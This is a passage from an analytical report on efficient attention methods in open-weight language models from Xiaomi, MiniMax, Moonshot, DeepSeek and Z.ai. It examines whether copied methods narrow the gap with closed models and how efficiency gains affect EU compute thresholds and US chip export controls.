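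The doubts that led MiniMax back to full attention remain. Its published comparison found almost no difference between sparse and full attention on RULER at 128,000 tokens, but the model tested had 109 billion parameters, while M3 has 428 billion. MiniMax had learned from MiniMax-01 that a method can match full attention on current benchmarks in a smaller model and still have a weakness that shows up in a larger one. By 2026, it evidently considered the saving worth that risk.

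### Why Xiaomi kept its sliding windows

Xiaomi adopted sliding-window attention, which MiniMax had rejected. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 39 layers that use a window of only 128 tokens and nine that use full attention. In its announcement of the model, Xiaomi called sliding windows "simple, efficient, and easy to use" and said they had outperformed linear attention in its tests. It also expected a fixed-size cache to fit easily into existing software, but it had to rebuild much of the cache system.

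Xiaomi's window layers depend on an attention sink, the learned term in the softmax that DeepSeek-V4 also uses. It is one extra number per head, which enters the denominator:

weight of token j = exp(a_j) / (exp(sink) + Σ exp(a_i))

Here a_j is the score of token j, and the sum runs over the tokens in view. Without the sink, the weights must add up to one even if nothing in view is relevant, so two tokens with scores of 0 would each get a weight of 0.5. With a sink of 2, each gets 1 / (7.39 + 2), or about 0.11, and the head contributes little. The sink should help most in a layer that attends to only 128 tokens, because the relevant text is often outside that window.

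Xiaomi compared four versions of a 32-billion-parameter model. It trained them on 250 billion tokens, then on another 40 billion in texts up to 32,768 tokens long.

| Test | Full attention | 128-token window, no sink | 128-token window, sink | 512-token window, sink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 57.3 | 54.9 | 58.3 | 58.3 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 54.7 | 52.4 | 56.1 | 54.9 |
| RULER, 32K | 89.4 | – | 89.4 | 84.7 |
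| NoLiMa (long input) | 49.7 | – | 51.2 | 38.5 |
| MRCR (long input) | 32.5 | – | 34.4 | 19.6 |

Surprisingly, the smaller window did better than the larger one on long inputs. Xiaomi suspects that a very short window forces the full-attention layers to learn to handle everything distant, and that with 512 tokens the window layers take on part of that job and do it badly. The company warns that its findings may depend on the model's size, data and training.

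Xiaomi and MiniMax got seemingly opposite results from different experiments. Xiaomi trained with windows from the start, while MiniMax added them to a model already trained without them. Xiaomi's comparison also stops at about 32,000 tokens, and up to that length MiniMax found little difference either. Xiaomi's successful window was 128 tokens, smaller than the 256 to 1,024 MiniMax had tried in small tests for *MiniMax-01* (2025) or the 4,096 Z.ai used.

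For longer inputs, Xiaomi reports that the finished MiMo-V2-Flash retrieved facts almost perfectly at up to 256,000 tokens. Xiaomi did not train a full-attention version of that model, so the result shows that windows can work at this length but not whether full attention would have done better. Retrieving one fact is also easier than the tasks on which MiniMax's windows failed.

The design remains in use after a year of competition from DSA. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes two models that still use 128-token windows, the larger with 60 window layers and 10 full-attention layers. One benefit is cheaper reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and learns from the results. In Xiaomi's training, attempts averaged roughly 110,000 to 150,000 tokens each, and producing them accounted for 43.8% of the $2.6 million Xiaomi spent on this stage for the larger model.

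Xiaomi does follow other labs' work and adopt some of it. It trained the V2.6 models with the older AdamW optimizer, then switched to a variant of Muon because AdamW became less efficient with the very large batches it wanted to use. Earlier research had warned that such a switch could harm a model, but Xiaomi saw no sudden jump in the loss. Xiaomi had less to gain from DSA than a company that still used full attention in every layer, because six sevenths of its layers already needed little compute and it had its own cache system.

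### Do published improvements carry over?

The experiments that Türkoğlu cites support MiniMax's caution about published results. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang, Chung and colleagues tested more than 40 changes to the transformer, the standard attention-based architecture, in a 223-million-parameter model. They kept the data and training settings the same and held either the parameter count or the amount of computation roughly constant.

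The few changes that helped were mostly small ones, such as a different activation function, or ones that made the model larger or slower. Others came from the same codebase the team used for its tests, which suggests the benefit may depend on implementation details. To check for mistakes, the team asked the inventors of 12 methods to review its code. Six replied, and all confirmed that it was correct. Extra tuning might have helped some methods, but most of the 25 attempts to tune the Universal Transformer failed to bring it up to the baseline.

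Zhao, Lu and colleagues at Tencent (2026) repeated the exercise with newer methods and larger models in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*. They tested 19 changes in a model of 1.2 billion parameters and compared average scores on 12 benchmarks. They trained the baseline three times to see how much its score varied by chance. Six changes seemed to help, six seemed to hurt and seven made no clear difference.

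With 19 tests at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or about 62%. Only two improvements remained after correction for this, and one failed in all three attempts to train it at 3 billion parameters. Among the larger models, all seven promising changes that finished training beat the baseline, but the team trained that baseline only once, so an unlucky run could have made all seven look good.

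Two of the methods that failed are related to methods in current Chinese models. Hyper-Connections, which DeepSeek developed into mHC, scored two percentage points below the baseline and became unstable at 3 billion parameters. Attention Residuals, which Moonshot uses in Kimi K3, scored six points below the baseline. Zhao and colleagues used a simplified form of Hyper-Connections and did no tuning for individual methods, and they acknowledge that both methods might help in much larger models. Still, the instability is consistent with DeepSeek's reason for developing mHC.

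These studies are less informative about methods that labs adopt to save money. A change that greatly reduces computation is worthwhile if it doesn't make the model noticeably worse, whereas one that saves no computation has to improve the model. The seven changes that made no clear difference would have been successes by the first standard. But Zhao and colleagues chose methods that needed almost exactly as much computation as the baseline, and they left out linear attention. They also trained on texts of 1,024 tokens. A DSA layer with the usual limit of 2,048 would select every token in such a text, so the experiment could not have detected its savings in computation or its errors. Narang and colleagues used texts of at most 512 tokens.

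Mixture of experts is an encouraging precedent. It was one of the few larger changes that helped in the 2021 study, where it added many parameters with little extra computation. Most large open-weight models now use it.

Part of the warning still applies to sparse attention. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, one replacement for the softmax raised the prediction loss by only 2.4% but lowered the average benchmark score by 16 points. A lab that judged a more efficient kind of attention by loss alone could miss a similar failure. The efficiency gains may not carry over either. Narang and colleagues found that one method needed far more operations than it should have because their codebase implemented it inefficiently. A lab that adopts DSA without suitable kernels could likewise reproduce the model's scores but not its efficiency.

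## Does fast copying speed up capability development?

A lab that copies an efficient method gets a model that costs less to run. Many people expect more than that, and think fast copying speeds up AI development as a whole. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, describe a recurring cycle. A leading lab makes an advance and jumps ahead, then other labs work out what it did, build it into their own models and close the gap. Moonshot has put a number on its own advances. According to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, it claims that K3's architecture delivers 2.5 times more intelligence per unit of compute. Claims like these fit together into an argument with four premises:

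1. The new methods save a large amount of compute.
2. Developers turn the savings into capability, through longer inputs, more reinforcement learning or larger models.
3. Other developers get the same savings within months, because the originators publish their methods.
4. Open models as a group therefore advance faster, and the gap to closed models narrows.

The first three premises support only part of the last one. If followers get the savings and use them well, open models will improve faster, but their gap with closed models will narrow only if closed models don't speed up by as much.

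### How much the methods save

Sparse attention saves a lot of compute only on long inputs. In a model shaped like GLM-5, full attention takes roughly 5 to 12% of the arithmetic at 4,096 tokens, depending on how one counts the width of its heads. The GLM-5 team began training on texts of about that length, so sparse attention could have saved at most that share of the compute for this stage.

A new attention method could save more in reinforcement learning, because the model's attempts at tasks can be very long. For Xiaomi's larger V2.6 model, generating these attempts accounted for 43.8% of the cost of this stage. If a new method halved that part, the whole stage would cost 22% less, and the same budget would cover 28% more training. Xiaomi's window layers already avoid much of the cost of attention, so a lab using full attention might gain more.

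Moonshot's factor of 2.5 covers much more than attention. In its K3 announcement, the company credits it to KDA, Attention Residuals and sparser experts "together with refined training and data recipes". *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, explains that the figure compares how much a model improves for a given amount of training compute, so Moonshot estimates that its K2 recipe would need 2.5 times as much compute to produce an equally good model.

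Such gains multiply, so the same total can be split between their causes in many ways. For example, the architecture contributed a factor of about 1.56 if better data and training contributed 1.6, but only about 1.14 if they contributed 2.2. Raschka gives some reason to favour a smaller share for the architecture, because he regards nearly all of K3's new components as ways to make the model cheaper to run, with Attention Residuals as the exception. KDA and Attention Residuals are also Moonshot's own methods, so even the correct split would not show how much K3 gained by copying.

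A lower price per token also doesn't guarantee a lower cost per answer. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that K3 generated about 130 million tokens on the Intelligence Index, a set of benchmarks run by the model-testing company Artificial Analysis. The median for other models was 63 million. The complete run cost $2,437, which was 29% less than with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 57% less than with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, but 3.4 times as much as with GLM-5.2. The paper concludes that K3 is a near-frontier model with a price typical of such models.

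### From savings to capability

A model that costs less to run can achieve more because users can afford more attempts. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 100 million tokens each to attack a simulated company network. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that, at the developers' list prices, a run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so one Opus run cost about as much as 71 V4-Pro runs.

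If V4-Pro had a 1% chance of success in each run, 71 independent runs would give it a 51% chance of succeeding at least once, but the extra runs would not help if it always got stuck at a step it could not solve. On average, V4-Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was not among the strongest models even then. Prices also include the developer's margin, so efficient attention can explain only part of the 71-fold price difference.

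Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than K3 on Agent Arena, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sparse attention on capability. Agent Arena uses real users' sessions to estimate how far a model's results lie above or below the average. According to the Chinese technology outlet ITHome, K3.1 Pro scored +5.1% and K3 scored +0.9%. To make K3.1 Pro, Moonshot replaced full attention with gated DSA in some of K3's layers, but it also put K3 through a large new round of reinforcement learning covering hundreds of fields. The Tribune's *China's Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro*, citing a company statement, reports that this training used significantly more computing resources. The gain could come from either change, or from both together if sparse attention reduced computation enough for Moonshot to do more training.

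Other models improved quickly without any change of attention. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI gives these scores for models from Moonshot and Z.ai:

| Model | Release | Uses DSA | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | No | 145.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | No | 148.2 |
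| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | No | 151.6 |
| GLM-4.7 | 22 December 2025 | No | 144.6 |
| GLM-5 | 11 February 2026 | Yes | 146.6 |
| GLM-5.1 | 7 April 2026 | Yes | 149.9 |

Moonshot gained six points in five and a half months without DSA. Z.ai gained two points with GLM-5, which introduced DSA along with many other changes, and another 3.3 with GLM-5.1, which kept the same architecture. The uncertainty ranges of neighbouring models overlap widely, so the exact differences mean little. Still, anyone who thinks DSA was a major cause of progress in this period has to explain why the Kimi models did so well without it. Shayne Longpre, a doctoral researcher at MIT, also emphasises post-training. He told Fast Company Middle East that the gap between closed and open models is shrinking. According to the article, this is because much of the progress now comes after a model's first release, through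 reinforcement learning, fine-tuning or more computation when the model is used.

### Learning from other models' outputs

A follower can also learn from a competitor's model without knowing how it works. In what is usually called distillation, the follower sends the model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Distillation is an alternative explanation for any narrowing of the gap, because it requires access to the stronger model but no published method.

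Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reviews the evidence. When DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on the outputs of its R1 reasoning model, the smaller model scored 94.3% on the mathematics benchmark MATH, close to R1's 97.3%. A version with 1.5 billion parameters still reached 83.9% on MATH, but only 28.9% on the harder AIME competition problems, where R1 scored 79.8%. Narrow skills seem to transfer well, though very small models cannot learn everything. Epoch AI guesses that, across a broad range of skills, training on another model's outputs can reduce the compute a follower needs several times over, but it calls the evidence for this weak.

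Distillation takes little data. Epoch AI says that around 4 billion tokens are enough to transfer much of R1's ability, and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. The Decoder suggests that K3's poor results in cybersecurity and mathematics, compared with its scores on popular benchmarks, could be another sign of distillation. The poor results could equally be because Moonshot trained less on those subjects.

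A developer can also use its own models as teachers. According to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*, DeepSeek trained more than ten specialised models for V4 and then trained a single model to learn from all of them. Signs of distillation therefore do not by themselves show that a model learned from a competitor's model. A follower that depends on a competitor's outputs can fall behind if the competitor keeps its best models private.

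### Estimates of algorithmic progress

How much a saving matters depends on how fast AI software is improving anyway. Researchers usually measure this algorithmic progress by the rate of decline in the training compute needed for a fixed level of performance. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which gives the best-known estimate, used models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the pre-training compute needed fell by about two-thirds each year.

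Newer estimates are mostly higher. The governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, examined models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of the Intelligence Index, it fitted a line through the models that had reached that level with less training compute than any before them. The team's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) reports that the compute needed to reach a given level fell by a median factor of 16 a year. An average weighted by the author's confidence in each line gives a factor of 60. The paper forecasts a factor of about 20 for the following year, with an 80% chance of a value between 2 and 200. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50.

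A copied method matters more when general progress is slower. If general progress cuts the compute needed for training by a factor of 16 a year, the requirement halves every three months. A borrowed method that halves the requirement then equals three months of progress. If the yearly factor is three, the same method equals about seven and a half months.

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. MIRI measures catch-up progress, the fall in compute needed to match what another model has already done, so its figure includes followers' gains from copying methods and learning from other models' outputs. It also includes post-training, which the 2024 estimate leaves out. Both newer estimates count improvements in data. Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek-V3 came almost six years after GPT-2, so progress of 10 times a year would imply a millionfold gain in efficiency between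 them. The two models' designs are too similar for that to be plausible, and Epoch AI thinks much of the improvement came from better data. Developers who train their models to do well on benchmarks can also inflate the apparent rate.

One of the models behind such estimates assumes that all labs have equally good software at any given date. In effect, it assumes that methods spread instantly, which DSA did not. Epoch AI reports Parker Whitfill's criticism that correcting this assumption could make the estimated growth up to nine times slower.

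*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues, questions whether a single yearly rate makes sense. Its experiments compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older recurrent design. According to Epoch AI, a modern transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an LSTM at a training scale of 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶, so the advantage grew about 2.6 times for each tenfold increase in compute. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the efficiency gains at 2023 scales, measured logarithmically, to the transformer and to a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

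Epoch AI puts the total gain in training efficiency at 2.23 times a year, or a factor of nearly 7,000 from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calculates that only a factor of about 2.6 is independent of scale, or roughly 9% a year. If that is right, the many smaller changes to architecture, including new kinds of attention, have done little to reduce the compute needed for training.

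Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments at no more than 10¹⁸ FLOP and extrapolated to 10²³, so their results call for caution. The 2024 study also looked for gains that grow with scale but found them too small to include in its main model. Neither study provides much evidence about sparse attention, because its savings depend more on input length than on training compute.

If large gains do depend on scale, they favour the developers with the most compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates this with an extreme formula:

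C = min(A, T) × T

C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Suppose A is 100, a follower has T = 50 and a leader has T = 200. The follower's capability is 50 × 50 = 2,500, and the leader's is 100 × 200 = 20,000. If a new method raises A to 200 for everyone, the follower's capability stays at 2,500 while the leader's rises to 40,000. Real methods are unlikely to have such a stark effect. The paper also suggests that researchers may have found mostly large-scale methods because they were looking for them while compute grew.

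### Leaders can use published methods too

Z.ai adopted DSA within months, but the typical outside adopter took about 13 months. Epoch AI points out that a copied method may also need a new training run of perhaps three months, during which the leading labs keep advancing. This delay affects DSA less because a lab can add it to an already trained model.

Even if every follower adopted sparse attention immediately, the effect on the gap between leaders and followers would still depend on what the leaders do. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of efficiency gains. The access effect lowers the cost of reaching a given level of performance, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect raises what each developer can achieve with the same spending.

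In a hypothetical example, a follower has 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute and scores 50 points, while a leader has ten times as much compute and scores 60. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points. A published method then halves the compute needed for any level of performance. The access effect is that a score of 60 now takes 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 10²⁶. The performance effect is that each developer that uses the method gains 10 × log₁₀(2), or about 3 points.

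| | Follower | Leader | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the method | 50 | 60 | 10 |
| Only the follower gains | 53 | 60 | 7 |
| Both gain | 53 | 63 | 10 |
| Both gain, and the leader doubles its efficiency again with a secret method | 53 | 66 | 13 |

In every case, the follower improves and gets closer to what the leader could do before. The gap narrows only in the second row, where the leader ignores the method or already has something just as good. Outsiders cannot tell which row is closest to reality because the architectures of the leading closed models are secret.

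Pilz and colleagues describe other conditions that change the result. If performance stops being useful above 62 points, the leader in the third row gains 2 points instead of 3, and further improvements help only the follower. A leader that triples its compute gains almost 5 points by itself. Leading labs have been raising their spending quickly and share less of their research than they once did, which makes the last row more likely.

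Epoch AI applies similar reasoning to real companies. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) combined. If all three benefit equally from a method, that ratio stays the same. Some benefits do go mainly to followers, because a lab that copies a proven method can skip many failed experiments. This could be valuable, since the survey in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* found that the largest algorithmic advances took large amounts of compute to develop and validate. But MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on compute for experiments than for their final training runs, so copying has not spared them most of that expense. Epoch AI doubts that copying helps followers enough to offset a tenfold difference in compute, and thinks learning from other models' outputs helps them more.

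### How far open models trail

If open models were catching up, their capability lag behind closed models should be shrinking. Researchers usually measure this lag by taking an open model's score and counting the months since a closed model first reached it.

The available measurements cover different abilities. Epoch AI has measured the lag on its general index twice, and its *Open-weight models* adds newer results for cybersecurity and for reasoning about furniture assembly. AISI compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro with closed models on 70 short cybersecurity tasks and on longer simulated attacks. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates the lag from Intelligence Index scores. *How far behind are open models* combines 17 benchmarks, eight of which are private (their questions are not freely available). ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026) quotes DeepSeek's own estimate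 from its V4 report and comments that the distance "feels further".

| Measure | Date | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General index | October 2025 | 3 | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek-V4, the developer's estimate | April 2026 | 3–6 | ChinaTalk |
| General index | May 2026 | 4 | Epoch AI |
| Intelligence Index, GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 3.4 | yaroslavvb |
| Cybersecurity tasks and simulated attacks | July 2026 | 4–7 | AISI |
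| Furniture assembly | September 2026 | 7 | Epoch AI |
| Cybersecurity index, GLM-5.3 | October 2026 | 6–7 | Epoch AI |
| Nine public benchmarks | 2026 | 4–6 | *How far behind are open models* |
| Eight private benchmarks | 2026 | 8–10 | *How far behind are open models* |

The longer lag on private benchmarks suggests that developers of open models train more on material that resembles the public tests. Part of the difference may instead come from how the models are tested. To avoid sending their questions to the developer, people who run private benchmarks often use another company's copy of an open model, which may work slightly worse.

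Analysts also disagree about whether the gap between open and closed models is shrinking. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each. They find that this time roughly halves with each era, from 8.5 months in the era of reasoning models to 4.8 months in the current era of agents. *How far behind are open models*, however, finds that the gap was smallest in January 2025 and has grown since.

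Much of this disagreement comes from how the two analyses treat DeepSeek-R1. OpenAI released o1-preview, the first major reasoning model, in September 2024, and R1 followed in January 2025. *How far behind are open models* measures the lag at separate score levels on each benchmark. R1 reached several of o1-preview's levels, which gives a lag of 4.3 months. Cloutier and colleagues average their benchmarks into one score, on which R1 was still 12 points behind, and they measure the lag up to R1's update in May, which gives 8.5 months. The lag will tend to appear to grow over time if the starting figure is 4.3 months, and to shrink if it is 8.5.

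The halving rule also rests on very few cases. Its latest figure is the time Kimi K2.6 took to pass Claude Opus 4.5. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did better than Opus 4.5 on their own benchmarks, and GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2. With that pair, the time fell from 8.5 months to six, well short of a halving.

A lag in months can shrink even if the distance in ability does not. If closed models gain 2 points a month and open models are 10 points behind, the lag is five months. If shared methods speed up both groups to 2.5 points a month, the distance is still 10 points but the lag is four months. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Intelligence Index. Its lag was only 3.4 months, but it was nine points behind Claude Fable 5, which had already reached 60. Soon afterwards, K3 scored 57.1 on the same version of the index, according to codepointer's *How Kimi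 K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, so one release removed about two thirds of that distance.

K3.1 Pro's results depend even more on the test, which makes it hard to give one figure for the gap. In Moonshot's own table, which ITHome reproduces, K3.1 Pro has a rating of 1,846 on GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis's test of professional work, and Claude Opus 5.5 has 1,866. On the usual scale for such ratings, K3.1 Pro would win about 47% of direct comparisons. On ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test, K3.1 Pro scored 20.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4. Agent Arena ranked K3.1 Pro first among open models but 13th overall.

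Open models trail closed ones most clearly in cybersecurity, although they can seem to have nearly caught up overall. AISI found that the lag had become shorter than the 6 to 10 months seen for models released during most of 2025, but warned that open models might not repeat the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber abilities of any open model at its release but was still significantly less capable than the best closed American models.

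None of these lags measures the effect of copying DSA. When Epoch AI made its May measurement, Z.ai was the only outside developer in Raschka's gallery with a DSA model, and most of the others released theirs after all the dated measurements in the table. A shorter lag in 2027 would fit the argument better, but it would still be weak evidence because so many other things are changing.

### An experiment to isolate the effect

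Moonshot could separate the causes of K3.1 Pro's improvement by training four versions of K3, two that keep full attention and two that use DSA. In each pair, one version would get the original post-training and the other the larger programme. Comparing the versions within each pair would show the effect of the extra training, and comparing the two pairs would show the effect of the attention method.

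That design would miss the main way an efficient method is supposed to help, which is by allowing more training on the same budget. Suppose DSA makes no difference at equal training, and both versions score 56 after the larger programme. If full attention needs so much more compute that the same budget covers only part of the programme, and the model scores 54, DSA has added 2 points. The experiment therefore needs a fifth version, with full attention and the same budget as the DSA version. Moonshot would also have to repeat each run, since the difference may be no larger than the chance variation between runs.

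The effect of copying should be measured against the best method the lab would otherwise have used, which is rarely ordinary full attention. The tests in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* come close to this comparison. Its developers could have kept Gated DeltaNet, which was already public, but replaced it with Moonshot's KDA. Besides the gains in mathematics, their models improved by 5 points on MMLU-Pro and by 2 to 4 points on educational tasks and information extraction. This is a reasonable estimate of what one lab gained from Moonshot's publication, though the tests were at a much smaller scale than K3.

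Several adopters would have to run such tests at a fixed budget before anyone could estimate how much copying speeds up the development of open models as a group. Estimating its effect on the gap between open and closed models would also require closed labs to disclose whether they use the same methods and how much they gained from them.

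## What efficiency gains do to compute thresholds and chip controls

The EU and a few US states place legal duties on developers that train a model with more than a set amount of compute, and the United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China. More efficient methods could weaken both kinds of rule. If a capability takes less compute each year, a developer can reach it without crossing a fixed threshold, and a lab that cannot buy the best chips can reach it with the ones it has. But sparse attention saves compute mainly on long inputs, and developers have traditionally done most of their training on short ones, so other methods may weaken these rules more.

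### Legal duties above a compute threshold

The EU's AI Act has two training-compute thresholds. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, a model that can generate language counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP. Its provider must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the law presumes the model poses systemic risk, and the provider must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report incidents and protect the model from cyberattacks.

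Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the legal test is whether a model has "high impact capabilities", so the Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains that a provider whose model exceeds the threshold can contest the presumption that it has these capabilities. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed many duties for high-risk systems, but National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes that the duties for general-purpose models stayed on schedule.

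California and New York set their thresholds for frontier models at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. California's law, SB 53, counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total.

### Which side of the line DeepSeek-V4-Pro is on

The usual estimate of six operations per active parameter for each training token gives, for V4-Pro,

6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

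This estimate is 3% below the EU threshold, but it leaves out attention, which probably makes up the difference. Rounding in DeepSeek's figures could not do so alone, since even 49.5 billion parameters and 33.5 trillion tokens would give 9.95 × 10²⁴.

One pass through V4-Pro's parameters takes 98 billion operations per token, and attending to one cache entry takes 262,144. The total therefore reaches 10²⁵ if attention adds about 3 billion operations per token, equivalent to attending to some 190 entries in each layer. The window of recent tokens supplies up to 128 of these. In a text of 4,096 tokens, the average token has about 2,048 others before it, which a CSA layer compresses into 512 entries and an HCA layer into 16. Attention then adds about 6%, bringing the total to 10.3 × 10²⁴. In a text of 65,536 tokens, attention and indexing together add about 16%, bringing the total to 11.3 ×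 10²⁴.

These additions are upper estimates for each length if the layers compress their entries throughout training. *DeepSeek-V4* says that the team packed several documents into each training sequence and did not let tokens attend across documents, so short documents reduce the share. Post-training raises the total. The Commission's guidelines also count fine-tuning and synthetic data generation, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. DeepSeek gives no compute figure for V4's specialist models or for the training that merged them. With all of this compute included, V4-Pro is more likely to be just above the EU threshold than just below it.

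The table gives the same simple estimate, without attention or post-training, for four models.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10²⁴ |
| GLM-5 | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |

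V4.1-Flash is the best concrete example of efficiency gains eroding compute thresholds. By DeepSeek's account, its base model is about as capable as V4-Pro's but needed less than half as much training compute, and it came out only five months later. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP probably covers V4-Pro but not V4.1-Flash. However, attention is only one of the differences between the two models.

The American state thresholds are too high to cover any of these models. Kimi K3, with 104 billion active parameters, would pass the EU threshold after 16 trillion training tokens, slightly more than Moonshot used for Kimi K2. It would need 160 trillion tokens to reach the state thresholds of 10²⁶ operations.

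### The methods that lower the count

Mixture of experts lowers these totals much more than sparse attention does. The legal thresholds are set in FLOP, and the parameters that a token skips add none. If V4-Pro used all of its 1.6 trillion parameters for every token, the same training would take about 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is above even the state thresholds. This comparison overstates the saving, because a model that used all its parameters could be much smaller and still match V4-Pro.

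Sparse attention saved no compute during most of GLM-5's training, because Z.ai added it near the end. DeepSeek introduced it earlier in training its V4 models. It started with dense attention on texts of about 4,000 tokens, lengthened them to 16,000, and turned on sparse attention when they reached 64,000. V4-Flash used dense attention for its first trillion tokens, so DeepSeek apparently trained it on most of its 32 trillion tokens in sequences of 64,000 or more. With dense attention throughout, DeepSeek would probably have used short sequences for most of the training, as other labs do. If so, sparse attention let DeepSeek train on longer texts but did little to reduce total training compute.

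The saving is clearer in reinforcement learning, where attempts at a task can be very long. Near the end of a 119,000-token attempt, a model shaped like GLM-5 would need nearly four times the arithmetic per token that its parameters alone require. DSA would cut this to about 1.3 times. If labs use a growing share of their compute for such training, sparse attention will increasingly affect the compute totals that regulators count.

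Most of the savings from sparse attention come after training, in computation that training-compute thresholds don't count. DeepSeek says V4's efficiency makes "further test-time scaling more feasible", meaning that a model can reason for longer to improve its answers. It also says *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* "substantially lowers the cost barrier" to running agents on long tasks. Two models trained with the same amount of compute can therefore differ in what their users can afford to do with them.

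### Revising a threshold or adding tests

The EU anticipated some of this in Article 51, which requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons. The Commission describes the 10²⁵ threshold as "currently under review". A recital reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V* adds that regulators should supplement the threshold with capability benchmarks and could consider how many people use a model.

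Regulators would have to lower the threshold a lot to keep up with some estimates of progress. If the compute needed for a capability falls by two-thirds a year, a capability that once took 10²⁵ FLOP takes 1.1 × 10²⁴ two years later. At MIRI's median rate, a 16-fold reduction a year, it takes 3.9 × 10²², which is below the threshold for a general-purpose model. A threshold set that low would cover a great many ordinary models.

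Whether a compute threshold should fall as training becomes more efficient depends on its purpose. If the aim is to examine new capabilities when they first appear, a fixed threshold can work for a long time, because the leading developers use efficient methods to train stronger models and keep using more compute. If the aim is to cover every model with a certain dangerous ability, a fixed threshold will miss models from followers that reach the ability later with less compute. The sharing of methods between labs mainly makes this second aim harder to meet.

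The law already stops developers from avoiding the threshold by distilling a larger model into smaller ones. Technology's Legal Edge reports that the European Commission also considers the original model's compute when it decides whether the smaller versions are general-purpose. The law does less to stop companies from avoiding the threshold by modifying another developer's model. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that does this takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A company that converted another developer's model to DSA with as little compute as Z.ai used to convert GLM-5 would use far less than a third.

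Capability tests address the problem more directly, since they measure the capabilities the law is meant to address, but they require skilled staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission gained the power to demand access to frontier models on 2 August 2026, when its evaluation unit had 36 staff. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, while testers need at least a partly trained model. Compute therefore remains useful for deciding which models to test first, even if it becomes a worse measure of what they can do.

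### The limits on chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and has changed the rules repeatedly. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, relaxed the rules for Nvidia's H200 and similar or weaker chips. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS would review each licence application individually instead of presuming it would refuse. Sellers could ship China at most half as many of these chips as they shipped to American customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test them, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remained off limits.

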